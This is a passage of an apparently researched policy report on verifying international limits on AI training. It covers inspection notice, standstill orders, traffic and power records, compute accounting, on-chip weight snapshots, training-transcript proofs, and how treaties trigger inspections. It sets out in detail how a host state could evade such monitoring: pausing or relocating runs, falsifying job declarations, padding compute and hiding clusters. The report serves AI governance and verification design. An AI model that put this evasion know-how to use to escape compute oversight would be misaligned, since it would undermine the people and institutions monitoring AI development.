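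Even a perfect inventory shows only where a run could go. To find out whether it went there, the verifier has to check how the host used its chips at every site. The illustrative run takes 24 million chip-hours, which is 10 percent of what a host with 100,000 declared chips has over the same 100 days. The host's accounts would therefore need to be accurate to well within 10 percent to expose the run. As with the daily job declarations described earlier, the host could hide that much chip use by making a false claim about efficiency.

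### Inspecting linked sites together

Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across a suspected network, because a distributed run can continue without individual sites. Simultaneous visits would force the host to stop every site at once and lose training time for the full length of the inspection. Inspectors could also compare records from different sites before the host could make them consistent. The visits would not catch the run in progress, since every site could stop within minutes of the announcement.

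This works only if the visits include every site that could take over the run. If the announcement names three of a host's ten data centers, the host can send the checkpoint to one of the other seven. If each site needed 30 inspectors, the team size that Tucker's workshop assumed for a large industrial complex, the verifier would need 300 people with the right skills to cover all ten.

Simultaneous inspections work only if the host has no undeclared cluster large enough to continue the run. Rahman is more optimistic about finding networks of small hidden sites, because evidence at one might lead inspectors to the others. But someone would first have to find one of the sites, and inspectors would then have to reach the rest before the host cleared them.

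### A standstill order

Extending the freeze proposed earlier for the inspected site would cover the remaining sites with fewer resources. When the verifier announced an inspection anywhere, the host would not be allowed to start new large jobs or enlarge existing ones at any of its large declared sites. Each site would send the verifier fingerprints of its current logs and checkpoints, and inspectors could visit it later if anything looked wrong.

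The order would prohibit restarting a stopped run at another declared site and would keep the other parts of a distributed run in place for later inspection. But the rule would need exceptions. Hardware failures interrupt large jobs several times a day, so hosts would have to be free to restart jobs they had already listed. A host could also present the moved run as extra customer demand, because companies that serve models to the public use more chips at busy times than at night.

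The burden on honest hosts depends on how long the order lasts. With 24 hours' notice and an 84-hour inspection, a standstill would last four and a half days. A host with ten sites, each inspected once every 30 days on a different date, would always be under a standstill. The verifier could reserve the order for challenge inspections, or end it as soon as all sites had delivered their fingerprints. A shorter order would be easier to accept, but the host could start the run elsewhere once the order ended.

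A standstill order does not prevent training on undeclared chips, since a host that has hidden a cluster will not obey the order there. The order also has no force in a country that has not joined the agreement. To continue the run in either place, the host would still have to move the checkpoint there.

### Records of traffic between sites

A record of the data leaving each site might show the transfer of a checkpoint, unless the host spread it over a day or more. Most traffic is encrypted, so the record would show how much data went where and when, but not whether it was a checkpoint. On a dedicated fibre link between two declared sites, the verifier could at least compare measurements from both ends.

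Distributed training is harder to recognize. With the compression that Lidin and colleagues used, an update for the illustrative model would shrink from 4 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes. Sending one every 20 minutes would take about 180 megabits per second from each site, which is little for a large data center. Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as very ineffective, because the small sites he considers need less than 40 megabits per second to pass 10²⁵ operations and can disguise their traffic pattern.

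The verifier could also limit how much data can leave. In Rahman's simulation, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs $31 million in hardware at 100 megabits per second but $2.8 billion at 10. An agreement could apply such a limit inside declared data centers, though imposing it on all internet users would be absurd. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests letting groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves while keeping their outside connections just fast enough to send text answers to customers.

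If each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second, an illustrative figure, a group of 128 would need only about four megabits per second to send its answers. At that rate, a compressed update of the illustrative model would take 15 hours to send, and 128 H100s could not hold the model's full training state anyway. The same rule would allow a whole building of ten thousand chips about 320 megabits per second, which is more than the updates need. The limit therefore has to apply to small groups of chips. Even then, MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* warns that low-communication training threatens the assumption behind such limits, and methods that need even less data would weaken them further.

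Traffic records can help a verifier find undeclared chips that exchange data with a declared site, because the verifier can ask what is at the other end of the connection. If all the sites in a distributed run are undeclared, their traffic never passes a monitored point.

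## What a stopped or moved run leaves behind

The second premise of the case against inspections is that what a stopped training run leaves behind does not reveal that the run took place. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can usually expect to find traces, because the work they look for contaminates the building where it happens.

### Nuclear residues and computing

IAEA inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories then search for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. According to the agency's 2003 reports on Iran, the country said that a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran had made centrifuge parts but had never tested centrifuges with nuclear material. Inspectors first visited in March 2003, but Iran did not let them take samples until August, and by then it had considerably altered the building. The samples still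 contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas, most recently in 2002.

Despite the five-month delay, inspectors still found evidence that the declaration was false. The particles alone did not establish where the highly enriched uranium came from. Iran said it had arrived on imported second-hand parts, and the IAEA later found that the evidence tended to support this for most of it.

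Computing has no real equivalent. A chip used for 100 days to train a model looks the same as one used for 100 days to answer customers' questions, and the next job overwrites what the last one left in memory. Forensic specialists can often recover deleted files from magnetic disks, but fast storage systems use solid-state drives, which tend to clear deleted data automatically.

The isotopes in a uranium particle reveal its level of enrichment, but most traces of computing don't show what the chips worked on. To find that out, inspectors need a copy of the model, a log detailed enough to describe the job, or someone who knows what the job was.

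The violator will keep at least a copy of the model, since producing it was the purpose of the run. The finished weights of the illustrative one-trillion-parameter model take up only 2 TB and are easy to store off-site. Baker and colleagues suggest that public information could reveal a forbidden model through the economic, scientific or military effects of its use, although perhaps only after it had caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage.

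### Who holds the traces

The table sorts the traces by who holds them. The lifetimes reflect common practice, but settings, contracts and national law can change any of them.

| Trace | What inspectors can learn from it | Usual lifetime | Separates training from permitted work? | Does the host alone control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held by the host** | | | | |
| Stored checkpoints | The model and how far training had got | Until the host deletes them | Yes, if inspectors can test them | Yes |
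| Scheduler and storage logs | Size and duration of jobs, times of large saves | Weeks to years | Partly | Yes |
| Chip, drive and network counters | Amount of work, data and errors | Since the last restart, or the life of the hardware | Rarely | Mostly |
| Management-controller records | Temperatures, power problems and faults in each server | Until a small log fills up | No | Yes |
| **Held by outsiders** | | | | |
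| Utility metering | Power use of the whole site | Years | No | No, unless the site makes its own power |
| Equipment suppliers' service data | Deliveries, repairs and replaced parts | Years | No | No |
| Network carriers' records | Amount of data sent between sites | Months for details, longer for bills | Rarely | No |
| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling and heat | Indefinitely | No | No |
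| **Known to people** | | | | |
| Memories of engineers, technicians and officials | The purpose of the run and any order to hide it | Years | Yes | No, but it can put pressure on them |

The host's own records are the most informative. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, keeps its list of past jobs indefinitely unless the administrator sets a limit. The host chooses the job names, so they prove little, but a job that held ten thousand chips for weeks would need an explanation whatever its name. But Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, deletes its more detailed measurements after 15 days by default, so they would cover only half of a 30-day gap between inspections.

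Storage logs can help inspectors recognize training by its regular saves. Hourly 14 TB saves would be hard to explain as anything else. If the logs are gone, the drives may still hold a lifetime count of the data written to them. Hourly saves over 100 days add up to 33,600 TB, but across a thousand drives that is only about 34 TB each, which ordinary use could also explain.

Chip counters have a similar weakness. NVIDIA's data center chips keep some error counts for the life of the chip, but their energy counter resets whenever the driver software reloads. Each server also has a management controller, a small separate computer that records hardware problems even when the main machine is off. Its log may go back months on a healthy server, but it covers the machine's condition rather than the job it was running.

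Outsiders such as utilities and manufacturers know less about the work than the host does, but the host cannot simply edit their records. A run that draws ten megawatts for 100 days uses 24 gigawatt-hours before cooling, and the utility keeps the billing data in case the customer disputes it. Manufacturers' repair records may also hold evidence. At the rate of hardware faults in Meta's Llama 3 run, the illustrative run would have about 370 faults in 100 days, some of which would lead to a repair or a replacement part.

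Satellite images are useful mainly because nobody can go back and retake them. The American Landsat satellites measure heat at a resolution of about 100 metres and pass over a given place every eight days, and their archive is public. An image taken under a clear sky on day 40 of a run will still be available on day 60. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, predicts that power draw, heat and network bandwidth will provide only some clues about what a data center is doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is difficult to classify work from power consumption when the opponent is a well-resourced state. Temporary access to the code would make this easier, because inspectors could then measure known jobs for comparison.

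How independent outsiders are depends on who the host is. A company cannot rewrite its utility's meter readings, but a government that takes part in the violation may be able to order the utility and the national carriers to cooperate. In that case, foreign chip manufacturers and satellites are better sources. Baker and colleagues note that some large data centers have power plants next door, so there may be no outside electricity bill.

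A run that moves to a second site leaves most of these traces at both sites. The host then has to keep two sets of records consistent with each other and with what outsiders know about both.

### Engineers, technicians and whistleblowers

The people who worked on a run are the only evidence outside the host's files that directly distinguishes forbidden training from permitted work. Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret run would use fewer, but it would still need researchers, cluster staff, and officials to order it. Engineers on a permitted project might also notice if someone had altered it to hide a secret run.

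Technicians can matter as much as scientists. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave a British newspaper photographs he had taken inside. Israel imprisoned him for 18 years. One employee can reveal a great deal, but few will volunteer if they risk similar punishment.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose a formal program. The host would regularly send all relevant employees to an office that the verifier had secured. Every visit would last the same time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Whistleblowers could receive money or asylum. The program would define what employees may disclose, and they could not disclose copies of models, data or code.

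Interviews can also expose a violation that no employee wants to report. An inspector could show an engineer the part of the declaration covering their own work and ask whether it is right. Baker and colleagues describe a low-technology version in which the employee reads the declaration on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representative can see. For a paused run, useful questions would be specific, such as which job a certain group of chips was running five weeks ago. To hide a violation, several employees would have to give the same false answer, and it would have to fit the electricity records.

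Baker and colleagues are unsure whether rewards and protection would work if a host limited the run to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and they expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

Nuclear inspectors have learned not to depend on declared sites alone. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the IAEA used to concentrate on declared plants and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The IAEA now also follows up tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites. When a training run is hidden or moved, a person who can tell inspectors which building it is in may help them more than any record inside that building.

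### Compute accounting

Inspectors who cannot find a run directly can look for the computing it must have used. In compute accounting, they compare what the chips could have done over a month or more with what the declared jobs required, as suggested earlier for daily job entries.

Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

If the jobs that the host declared and the verifier checked account for 5 million hours, the host has to explain the other 2.2 million. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, those hours could produce about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of a 10²⁵ threshold. One month's gap would not prove a violation, but if the gap stayed the same every month, the unexplained total would pass the threshold after about 95 days.

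The calculation covers the whole period, so a pause on the day of the visit barely changes it. An 84-hour stop takes up less than an eighth of a 30-day month.

The main uncertainty is how many chip-hours a declared job really needed. The verifier can calculate the job's operations from the model and data, and then convert them:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilization)

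Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum that goes into useful work. A chip with a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. A declared job of 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations accounts for the 5 million chip-hours in the example at 40 percent utilization, but for 4 million at 50 percent and 6.7 million at 30 percent. The unexplained part could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 million to 3.2 million chip-hours, depending on the utilization estimate.

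Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilization, so that a host cannot hide a run behind jobs it claims were slow. But an honest host with mediocre software could not then account for all its hours. They suggest the verifier could help such a host reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation, though that would mean giving technical help to a rival.

Idle time is the simplest innocent explanation for a gap. In the example, it would mean about 3,000 of the 10,000 chips sat unused for the whole month, which should show in the site's electricity records. This test fails if the chips were busy with work that the host cannot or will not document.

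False declarations are harder to deal with, particularly if the host says that the chips were serving customers. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier rerun a random sample of customers' requests on secured chips and compare the answers with the originals. Exact reproduction appears feasible if both sides calculate with whole numbers of the same precision. Storing the requests would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing them. Privacy is a greater obstacle, since some AI companies promise some customers that they will store nothing. The host could keep only a random sample, or large customers could keep their own logs. Baker and colleagues also consider storing the data for only a few days, which would limit the sample to work done shortly before the inspection.

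A declaration can also be padded to attribute more computing to a job than the job used. Verifiers can search for work that appears twice and examine the code for steps that serve no purpose. Baker and colleagues consider unnecessary steps the harder problem.

If a gap remains, the verifier could ask for clarification, investigate that site more closely or, in an extreme case, demand a temporary shutdown. The draft treaty would require the owner to switch off chips if its inspectorate could not get sufficient assurance that the chips were not doing prohibited work. Inspectors or approved devices would then check that they stayed off.

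### Snapshots saved on the chips

Compute accounting can show that hours are missing, but not which model used them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes saving small pieces of evidence during training. The proposal relies on firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip.

At random moments, the firmware would briefly halt the chip and copy the part of the model in the chip's memory to the host's storage. It would also hash that copy and either store the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign the hash and send it to a server the verifier trusts. The host would keep the weights, so the model would stay secret.

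Inspectors would later choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, check for tampering and read the hashes. They could do this at the data center, or the host could send the servers to a neutral site. For each hash, the host would have to produce the matching weights and a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order, and the intermediate checkpoints that led to those weights. Stopping the run before the visit would not remove hashes already stored on the chips.

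The number of chips to inspect depends on how many of them hold incriminating evidence. Let φ be the share of the host's chips that worked on the run, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and t the number of days the run continued after passing the threshold. Snapshots from before that point do not prove a violation, because the host might still have stopped in time. The share of all chips with an incriminating snapshot is

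q = φ × (1 − e^(−f × t))

and the chance that a sample of s chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^s

Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days, so f is 0.1. Suppose the host owns 100,000 chips and used 10,000 of them for the illustrative run. By day 60, the run has been above 10²⁵ operations for 31 days, and q is about 0.095. Inspecting 23 chips gives a 90 percent chance of finding proof. One day after the run passed the threshold, inspectors would have had to inspect 241 chips for the same chance. For this reason, Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the threshold.

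Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the whole world would need, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To detect a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end with 90 percent probability, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000, that would take 232 people, slightly fewer than the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI's estimate of 15.7 million H100-equivalents is about half the computing power Shavit assumed, so the total could roughly double before exceeding that assumption. The estimate of 232 inspectors doesn't include the work of checking the transcripts.

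The scheme has problems that more inspectors would not solve. Many existing chips lack the security features it needs. A state with unlimited physical access can probably defeat the protections on a chip, so Shavit relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. The firmware also has no straightforward way to distinguish training a model from other work, such as simulating the climate. Until somebody solves this, some chips would have to be exempt, and a violator would want to use those.

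### Proving how a model was trained

The snapshots are useful only if inspectors can tell a true transcript from a false one. Shavit would test transcripts by repeating randomly chosen stretches of training, much as inspectors could test mailbox entries. Unlike the mailbox test, this one would run on a trusted cluster, a set of isolated machines that both sides have checked. The host would supply the data there, and only the result would leave.

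An honest transcript may not reproduce exactly. Computers round decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that these small differences can accumulate over a training run until the final model is different. If inspectors allow for large differences, a false transcript is also more likely to pass.

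In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty for one model by fixing the order of every calculation, which slows computation somewhat. Anyone can repeat a single step of its pretraining on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. The order of the training data does not depend on the number of machines, so a run that stops and resumes on a smaller cluster still follows the same path. The model has 1.61 billion parameters, less than a five-hundredth as many as the illustrative trillion-parameter model.

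A training history can be reproduced exactly and still have been fabricated afterwards. One defence is to make the host commit to parts of the transcript before training begins, when it cannot yet know what the weights will be. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) had the developer commit to the random seed used in training. Their verifier could also test whether a given item was part of recent training, because a model temporarily has an unusually good memory of data it has just seen. These checks caught every attack then known from earlier research on such proofs, but the paper did not prove that new attacks would fail.

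This approach is difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its training data during the run and the host cannot commit to that data in advance. Another problem is that a host could declare one long run as several short ones. Shavit's partial answer is to require every run to start from random weights generated from a short, known seed, so that a host could not present a partly trained model as a new one. An agreement would still need a rule for the many legitimate jobs that improve an existing model.

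*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a fingerprint of the model, the optimizer state and the data at every training step. The fingerprints form a signed chain, and altering one later breaks the chain. The system also repeats randomly selected steps as a check. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to about 2 billion parameters. At the upper end of that range, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. Purely mathematical proofs would require less trust, but Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow. One such method needs almost a second per training step for a model with only 10 million parameters.

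Liu and Sharma designed their system to help scientists trust each other's published results. Its practical version assumes that the developer cannot forge or modify a protected program running on the developer's own machines. This assumption is reasonable for a research group but weak for a state. A valid certificate also covers only the run it describes, so it doesn't show whether the host trained something else on other chips.

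Working software therefore exists for small, cooperative training runs. Shavit's design was high-level, and the snapshot firmware, a reliable test for false transcripts and trusted clusters for international use had yet to be built. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of its verification methods needed years of research, and the experiments published since then fall far short of testing them on a frontier run against a hostile state.

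### What would survive several days of warning

Billing data, manufacturers' repair records and satellite images would survive five days of warning almost untouched. Staff would still remember the run, although their employer would have had time to brief them. Lifetime counters in chips and drives would probably survive too, unless the host replaced the hardware. With this evidence, inspectors could challenge a claim that a site had been idle by showing that it had been busy for months, but they could not show that it had been training a forbidden model.

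Checkpoints, scheduler logs and storage logs could settle that question, but inspectors cannot rely on them if the host has had sole control of them for five days after learning of the visit. The second premise is therefore close to true for a well-prepared host today, unless a knowledgeable employee talks. The premise is much weaker if the agreement protects the host's records before any inspection is announced.

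The first protection is a duty to keep job logs and checkpoints. A missing log, which might otherwise reflect only routine cleanup, then becomes a violation that inspectors can establish without knowing what the log contained. The required period should be much longer than the average interval between visits. If inspections come at random, once every 30 days on average, about 5 percent of the intervals will exceed 90 days. Job logs are small enough to keep for a year, and 90 days of daily checkpoints would take 1,260 TB, a minor expense for the owner of ten thousand chips.

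A host that must keep records can still change them, so something outside its control has to fix their contents in place early. Mailbox entries would do this for declared jobs. The verifier could also install instruments, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes for all traffic entering and leaving a data center.

Carriers' detailed records may expire before anyone asks for them. The verifier could have a standing arrangement with carriers to keep the data for large sites, since a request about one particular site might alert the host. Inspectors also have to meet staff before there is any suspicion. An engineer who first meets an inspector five days after the notification has probably already spoken to the company's lawyers, and will know that everyone is watching to see who asks for a private conversation.

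## Who can call an inspection and how often

Preserved records and employees' memories of a run are useful only if someone sends inspectors to collect the evidence. An agreement has to settle who can call an inspection, on what grounds, and how many times a year. The inspectorate might act on a state's accusation, a vote, a random draw, an instrument reading past a set limit, or a tip.

### Five ways to start an inspection

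When one state accuses another, inspectors can visit any building, including one the host never declared. The accusation is hard to keep secret, as Tucker's workshop recognized. How often inspections happen then depends on how willing states are to accuse each other.

Requiring a vote slows an inspection down, and how much depends on the voting rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Under the test-ban treaty, the accuser must win approval from at least 30 of the Council's 51 members, who can take up to 96 hours to decide. A host with a friend on that Council could use those four days to stop a training run, move it and start deleting files.

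A random draw can trigger inspections without an accusation or a vote, and the agreement can fix the inspection rate in advance. The draw covers only declared sites, and both sides have to trust it. The verifier could choose a secret number at the start of the year and give the host a cryptographic hash of it. Each morning the host would supply a new number, and an agreed formula would combine the two numbers to determine whether there is a visit that day, with visits on one day in 30 on average. The host could not steer the result without knowing the secret number. When the verifier revealed that number at the end of the year, the host could check that the dates were random. Nobody could leak the schedule, because nobody would know before each morning whether there would be a visit that day. But inspectors would have to live close enough to leave the same day.

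An instrument can raise an alarm within minutes, but only about something it measures. The host will often know when it has crossed the limit, so it may expect the inspection. How often inspections happen depends on how often the alarm goes off, including false alarms.

Someone who gives a tip may know both the building and the training run to inspect. But if inspectors arrive soon afterwards, the host will look for anyone who could have recently talked to them. Waiting a few weeks protects the source but lets the run continue for longer. The verifier could also hide the visit among random inspections, but if the host can check the random draw afterwards, it will see that the date wasn't drawn.

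### A right that no state has used

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection even if the suspected violation does not affect it. No member requested one between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have preferred to ask for missions designed for each case, which the OPCW has carried out in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere.

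More recent disputes have followed the same pattern. In July 2025 Ukraine asked the OPCW's governing body to set up an investigation into Russia's alleged use of banned munitions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*. On 5 March 2026 five European states sent Russia a formal request for clarification, a milder step under the same article of the treaty. Russia replied on 13 March. On 4 May France followed up with another letter, which appears in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

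An eight-day exchange of letters would give a data center a long warning. States also disagree about whether such an exchange is required. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a member must exhaust all consultations before it requests a challenge inspection, while the European Union reads the text as encouraging consultation without requiring it. Drafters of an AI agreement would need to settle this explicitly, because the host would learn from a required consultation what the accuser suspected before the formal warning time began.

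Because no member has ever called a challenge inspection, some have also neglected to prepare for one. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the Convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. This overdue paperwork could delay the first challenge inspection by days.

### Four explanations and the case of Syria

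Commentators have suggested four main reasons why states hold back from calling inspections. They may fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. They may lack evidence, or be unwilling to reveal it. They may worry that inspectors will find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state. Or they may have easier ways to investigate.

Syria is a good test because the suspicion was so strong. It joined the Convention in September 2013, the day after UN investigators reported a large chemical attack near Damascus, but the attacks continued. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden cites a count of at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war, about 98 percent of them attributed to the government, and argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection.

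Fear of retaliation explains little here. After a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites. Governments willing to do that probably did not fear a Syrian request to inspect one of their factories. But Greengarden may be too confident that the Executive Council would block such a request as frivolous. He points out that 11 friendly members are enough to stop the Council from blocking the original request, but the same rule would protect Syria's request.

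A lack of evidence is also a weak explanation. The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its intelligence sources. Tucker suggested that this was why the United States never requested an inspection of Iran after accusing it in 2000 of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. For Syria, Greengarden notes, thousands of public videos showed the effects of attacks. Those videos could not show where the government stored its chemicals, and a challenge request must name a site, but the three governments could have named the sites they had chosen as missile targets.

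The risk of a clean finding was more serious. One target of the missile strikes, the Barzah research center near Damascus, was already under special inspection twice a year. The OPCW gave notice of the first visit on 19 January 2017, but Syria had it postponed on security grounds and admitted the team only on 25 February. The inspectors did not see every area. They found none of the chemicals on the treaty's lists during that visit or the next, in November. After the strikes, scientists from the center said it had been making medicines, and the inspection results partly supported their claim.

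The Convention sets no limit on requests, so an accuser can ask for another inspection, but each clean result makes the next request harder to justify. This problem would be worse for data centers. If a training run can stop in minutes, an accuser that relies on catching it in progress should expect a clean result even when its suspicion is correct. States would have little reason to request inspections unless inspectors could also examine records from before the visit.

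The main explanation is that other routes were available. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) describes a fact-finding mission that the OPCW created in 2014 to establish whether attacks had taken place. The mission could begin work without a formal accusation from any state. The OPCW also created a separate team to examine gaps in Syria's declarations. In 2015 the UN Security Council added a joint body to identify those responsible for attacks. That body blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017, after which Russia vetoed the extension of its mandate.

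A 2013 decision also gave states an easier version of the challenge inspection. It let OPCW inspectors visit any Syrian site that a member named as part of the weapons program, unless the organization's Director-General considered the visit unwarranted or the parties could resolve the matter by consultation. Bertha found no record that any member used this right and no document explaining why, but it seems unlikely that the formal procedure was the only thing that deterred states.

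The replacements did better at investigating attacks than at finding hidden stocks. By May 2026 inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 of Syria's declared production facilities, according to the OPCW (2026). But Syria's declarations had been incomplete. In a statement, the OPCW (2025) accused the previous Syrian authorities of 12 years of "obstruction and deception". In January 2026, with the new government's cooperation, inspectors visited a military base that held undeclared items. In July the Executive Council approved plans to destroy part of a newly declared stockpile, including materials for a nerve agent, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*.

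A change of government opened those sites. Nobody can tell whether a challenge inspection would have found the stocks sooner, since Syria might have refused entry or moved the stocks. The record is still discouraging for an AI agreement. Chemical attacks leave victims and contaminated ground, so investigators could start there without naming a secret site. A forbidden training run harms nobody while it is going on, so the parties would have fewer ways to start an investigation without accusing one another.

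### Three inspections or seven

The INF Treaty avoided accusations by giving each side a quota of visits. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year to the other's declared sites for the first three years, then 15, and later 10. Neither side had to give a reason for a visit, so the inspecting side could follow up a tip without revealing that it had one. In exchange, the host knew that the number of visits was limited.

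The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a yearly number of inspections in 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some tremors. As Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. They finally agreed to ban all tests except those underground, which were the ones that required inspectors.

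No measurement could have shown that three inspections a year were too few or that seven were enough. If there were 70 ambiguous tremors a year, an invented figure, three visits would cover 4 percent of them and seven would cover 10 percent. Better instruments would leave fewer ambiguous tremors, and inspectors would choose the most suspicious ones, but some doubt would remain with either quota. Each government had to decide how much doubt it could accept and how much foreign access it would allow to reduce that doubt. Daley calls both numbers political judgments for this reason.

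For data centers, a quota of that size would be very small. If a host had ten large declared sites, seven visits a year would bring inspectors to each site about once every 17 months. A 100-day run at one of them would receive 0.19 visits on average, or 0.08 if the quota were three visits a year. The illustrative case earlier used a rate of one visit per site every 30 days, which would require about 122 visits a year across the ten sites. That is about six times the 20 short-notice visits a year that the INF Treaty at first allowed each side. However, a brief check of a monitoring device would be much easier to accept than a full inspection.

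Under an annual quota, the host also knows when the year's visits have run out, a weakness that the pausing problem makes worse. If the verifier has used its last visit by the middle of September, the host can run continuously for 100 days and save its preparations for January. The verifier can hold back its last visit, but it will be reluctant to use it on a weak suspicion. Negotiators could let unused visits carry over, or return each visit to the quota after a random delay that only the verifier knows. They could also exempt challenge inspections from the quota, as long as the accuser gave reasons.

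### What the AI proposals specify

Proposals for AI agreements give much more detail about what to monitor than about who can send inspectors. A draft treaty linked to MIRI, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, has the most precise rules on training. Its Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A party must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it begins, and an international agency then has 30 days to respond or ask for more time. The party must hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and provide checkpoints on request.

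At the speeds assumed for the illustrative run, ten thousand chips would pass the reporting threshold in 42 minutes and the threshold for the ban in about three days. Almost any serious training job on such a cluster would therefore be either declared or illegal, and a 100-day run would be in violation for 97 days. Article IV also sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, which makes it harder to present one long run as a series of short ones.

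The article covers pausing only as a step the agency can order if a declared run shows worrying behaviour. It doesn't cover a host pausing an undeclared run to hide it, and it leaves the details of monitoring to an annex. But a party that discovers a run above the threshold must report it and stop it, and may resume only with the agency's approval. A host that quietly stopped a run before a visit and restarted it afterwards would break this rule as well as the ban.

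In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rely mostly on hardware. They would install special-purpose devices in data centers and build a separate center, checked by both sides, where sensitive computations could be verified without exposing secrets. They think rules on data center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They assume developers will be able to split training across many sites with little loss, so the plan would have to cover small data centers too.

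*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, is the proposal that deals most directly with who starts an inspection. It suggests a permanent monitoring network that would draw on power grid data, chip exports, patterns in cloud use and information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites in response to anomalies or requests from states, and would also visit the most important sites routinely. An unusual reading could trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no state would have to make an accusation.

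| Proposal | What starts a check | Notice and frequency | Access | A run that pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Article IV, If Anyone Builds It | A report before training, or worrying results | 30 days to review a report; monitoring left to an annex | Code, supervised data access, checkpoints | Covers ordered pauses, but not pauses meant to hide a run |
| Harack and colleagues | Devices installed in data centers | Not tied to visits | Computations, with secrets protected | Depends on what the devices recorded before the pause |
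| Baker and colleagues, with six layers of verification | Gaps in computing accounts, reports from staff, intelligence | No periodic visits among the six layers | Chips, networks, sensors and staff | Accounts cover the time before the pause |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Anomalies, state requests, routine visits | Neither stated | Left for later work | Not discussed |

Continuous monitoring is the common element, and it does more to counter pausing than any choice of what triggers an inspection. Even if an automatic alarm sent the inspectors, the host would have changed the work on the chips before they arrived, so they would need records from before the visit to see what had been running.

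### Letting an instrument decide

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want automatic triggers because they think states do not request challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful protector. Syria partly fits this explanation. Russia would have needed 30 other votes to block a request in the Executive Council, but it could and did use its Security Council veto to protect Syria afterwards. The explanation is hard to test more widely because states have not requested challenge inspections of countries without protectors either.

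An automatic trigger would also work differently in an agreement between two rivals. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in past arms treaties. International bodies ran only 21 percent of them, but nine of the 13 that involved challenge inspections. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. If the United States and China followed that pattern, the alarm would go to a rival government. The inspection would be automatic only if both had agreed in advance that neither could ignore an alarm or refuse entry.

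False alarms are the most practical objection. A system that checks 100 sites once a day and wrongly raises an alarm in 1 percent of checks would produce 365 false alarms a year. If each led to a full inspection, that would be far more than most hosts would accept. A sudden stop in training would be an especially bad trigger, because hardware failures and other interruptions would have set it off eight or nine times a day during Meta's largest Llama 3 run. Unexplained computing over several weeks is a better trigger because short failures hardly affect it, but the alarm would come later.

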